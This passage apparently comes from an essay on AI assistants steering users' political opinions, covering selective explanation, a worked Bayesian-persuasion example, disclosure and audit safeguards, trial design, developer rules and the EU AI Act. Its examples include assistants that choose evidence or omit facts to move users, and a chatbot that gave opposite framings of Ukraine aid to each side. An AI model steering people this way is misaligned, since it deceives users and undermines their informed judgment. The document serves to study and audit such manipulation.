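The same is true of feelings. A person whose opponents want to take away her right to vote has good reason to be hostile, and making her feel warmer toward them could be a mistake. On the trickery account, it might even be manipulation, since it would replace a fitting emotion with an unfitting one. But if she is hostile because she wrongly believes they want to take away her vote, correcting that belief gives her a good reason to feel differently.

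This is a good reason for an assistant to aim for accuracy rather than warmth or moderation. Accurate information would calm people who are hostile because of a mistaken belief, without pressing others to give up their anger.

Accidental slant in an explanation doesn't justify deliberate slant. A defender of deliberate slant could argue that no explanation is neutral, because an assistant has to put something first and leave something out. Defenders of nudges, small changes in how people see their options, make a similar argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers it with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers will inevitably bump into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

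### Subtler ways to steer

An assistant could make users warmer toward the other party by playing an unusually agreeable opponent, as some bots did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Every sentence could be polite and plausible, but the warmth would depend on users not finding out that most opponents are less agreeable.

Most disputes have more than two sides, so an assistant can steer a user by choosing which opposing view to explain. If a user thinks her country admits about the right number of immigrants, the other side could be people who want far fewer or people who want far more. An assistant that always explains the first group's view teaches her that the alternative to her view is restriction. It may also make her position seem generous, whereas explaining the second group's view would make it seem strict. The assistant could avoid this by asking which opponents she means or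 by briefly describing both groups.

Explaining the other side can become steering when it moves everyone to the same position. After talking to the depolarizing chatbot, 7.5 times as many people chose the middle answer as in the control group. Convergence can also be unintended, as with the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. Some convergence is good, since people with the same information should agree more often. But if one newspaper gets something wrong, readers of other papers can point it out. A mistake in an assistant that hundreds of millions of people use would be harder to notice, because so many of them would have learned it from the assistant.

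**Choosing what to reveal.** An assistant could also have aims of its own or serve a company that does. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out a standard economic model of this situation. In the model, a sender can't lie but can choose what evidence to produce, and the receiver is perfectly rational and knows how the sender chooses.

Suppose there are 100 policy proposals, of which 30 would work, and a user supports a proposal only if it has at least a 50 percent chance of working. With no further information, each has a 30 percent chance, so she supports none. The assistant's goal is to get her to support as many as possible. It arranges the evidence so that all 30 good proposals look promising, along with 30 of the 70 bad ones.

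| | Would work | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence looks promising | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Evidence looks poor | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Exactly half of the promising proposals would work, so she is right to think each has an even chance. She supports 60 proposals, but she would have supported 30 if the assistant had told her everything it knew.

The assistant steers a user who isn't gullible, without saying anything false, by selecting evidence that is just strong enough to act on. Real users could do worse than this one because they don't know how an assistant selects its evidence, but they can also ask someone else, which could help them do better.

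### Which safeguards would work?

Telling users that an AI will try to persuade them deals with only part of the problem. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants in the election experiments knew this, and the AI still persuaded them. The same was true in the experiments on conspiracy beliefs. Disclosure is still worthwhile because it lets people refuse the conversation or look for another source.

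Disclosure would be more useful if it covered what the assistant tells other people. If users had been able to press a button to see the answer given to someone on the opposite side, they would soon have noticed that the assistant described Ukraine aid as cheap to one side and expensive to the other.

Letting users choose works better in principle. If someone asks for the strongest case against her own view, the assistant isn't steering her by providing it, because she chose the direction herself. But most people will never change the default settings, so the company still decides what they get. And given a choice, many users prefer an assistant that agrees with them.

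Fact-checking is necessary, given how much accuracy fell in the most persuasive conversations. But it wouldn't have caught the Ukraine chatbot, whose arguments had all passed a fact-check. David Rand, who worked on the election experiments, told Waldron that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission." A checker would have to look for omissions as well as false claims, and compare the answers given to both sides.

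Outside audits could check whether an assistant is steering its users. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers used a suitable method. They randomly assigned people either to a model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI that tried to persuade them, or to a comparison group. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much people change, across nine studies with 10,101 participants. An audit needs both measures because a model can try to manipulate people and fail, or change their minds honestly.

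Auditors would also have to test the finished product, not just the model. Fisher et al. and Walter steered people using ordinary commercial models and at most a few pages of hidden instructions. Vargiu and Nai call for companies to disclose what they train models to achieve. That would help, but hidden instructions can change a model's behavior without any training.

### A test that allows people to change their minds

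In a trial, researchers could require an assistant to make users more accurate about their opponents without shifting the users' own positions in a direction someone else has chosen. This is a better standard than requiring that their positions not change. Suppose a man supports a new dam because he thinks its opponents just dislike change. He then learns that they are worried about a downstream village he had never heard of. If he changes his mind, the assistant has done nothing wrong. Leaving out the village to keep his opinion stable would also have steered him.

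Honest information can move most people in the same direction, as it seems to have done on many proposals in America in One Room. So a shift in one direction is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove steering.

Checking only the average position would also miss some steering. In the invented example below, half the users start at 2 on a seven-point scale and half start at 6. All three assistants reduce misperceptions by the same amount.

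| | Users who started at 2 | Users who started at 6 | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Fair assistant | 2.2 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Assistant that favors the high end | 3.0 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Assistant that favors the middle | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Researchers can detect the second assistant's effect from the overall average, but not the third's. The overall average would also have barely changed with the Ukraine chatbot. Liberals' average moved from 4.70 to 4.53 and conservatives' from 2.84 to 2.95, so with equal numbers of each, the overall average would have gone from 3.77 to 3.74. Researchers should therefore report changes separately for each side, along with the spread of opinions.

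The fair assistant in the example also brought the two sides slightly closer, so convergence alone doesn't show that an assistant is steering. Researchers could have a comparison group read reasons that real opponents wrote, in a version both sides had accepted as fair. If the assistant moved people much further than those reasons did, researchers would need to find out why. It might have explained the reasons more clearly, or selected them to persuade. Reading a sample of the conversations would help researchers tell which.

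The trial would also have to be large, because reliably detecting a shift of d = 0.1 takes about 1,570 people per group, by the formula in the previous section.

### Developers' rules and European law

The largest developers already have rules against steering. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, tells them not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. It says that steering can include emphasizing points selectively and leaving out viewpoints. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to offer balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. It also says Claude should be able to make the case for a position in terms its supporters would endorse, which is close to the Ideological Turing Test.

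According to the constitution's check for manipulation, something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. The two lists of arguments about Ukraine would be hard to defend by that standard.

These documents describe what the companies want their models to do, and a model may behave differently. They also focus on steering that comes from the model itself, but businesses that build products on these models write their own instructions. Whether users are steered therefore depends largely on which instructions a model will refuse.

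Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. It applies only if that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

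These conditions probably exclude most of the steering described here. It would be hard to show that anyone suffered significant harm from moving less than half a point on a question about Ukraine, even if a chatbot moved millions of people that far. The Act is better suited to cases where a chatbot tricks someone out of their savings. Walter sees it as a starting point for governing persuasive AI but warns that foreign governments trying to destabilize a democracy would ignore it.
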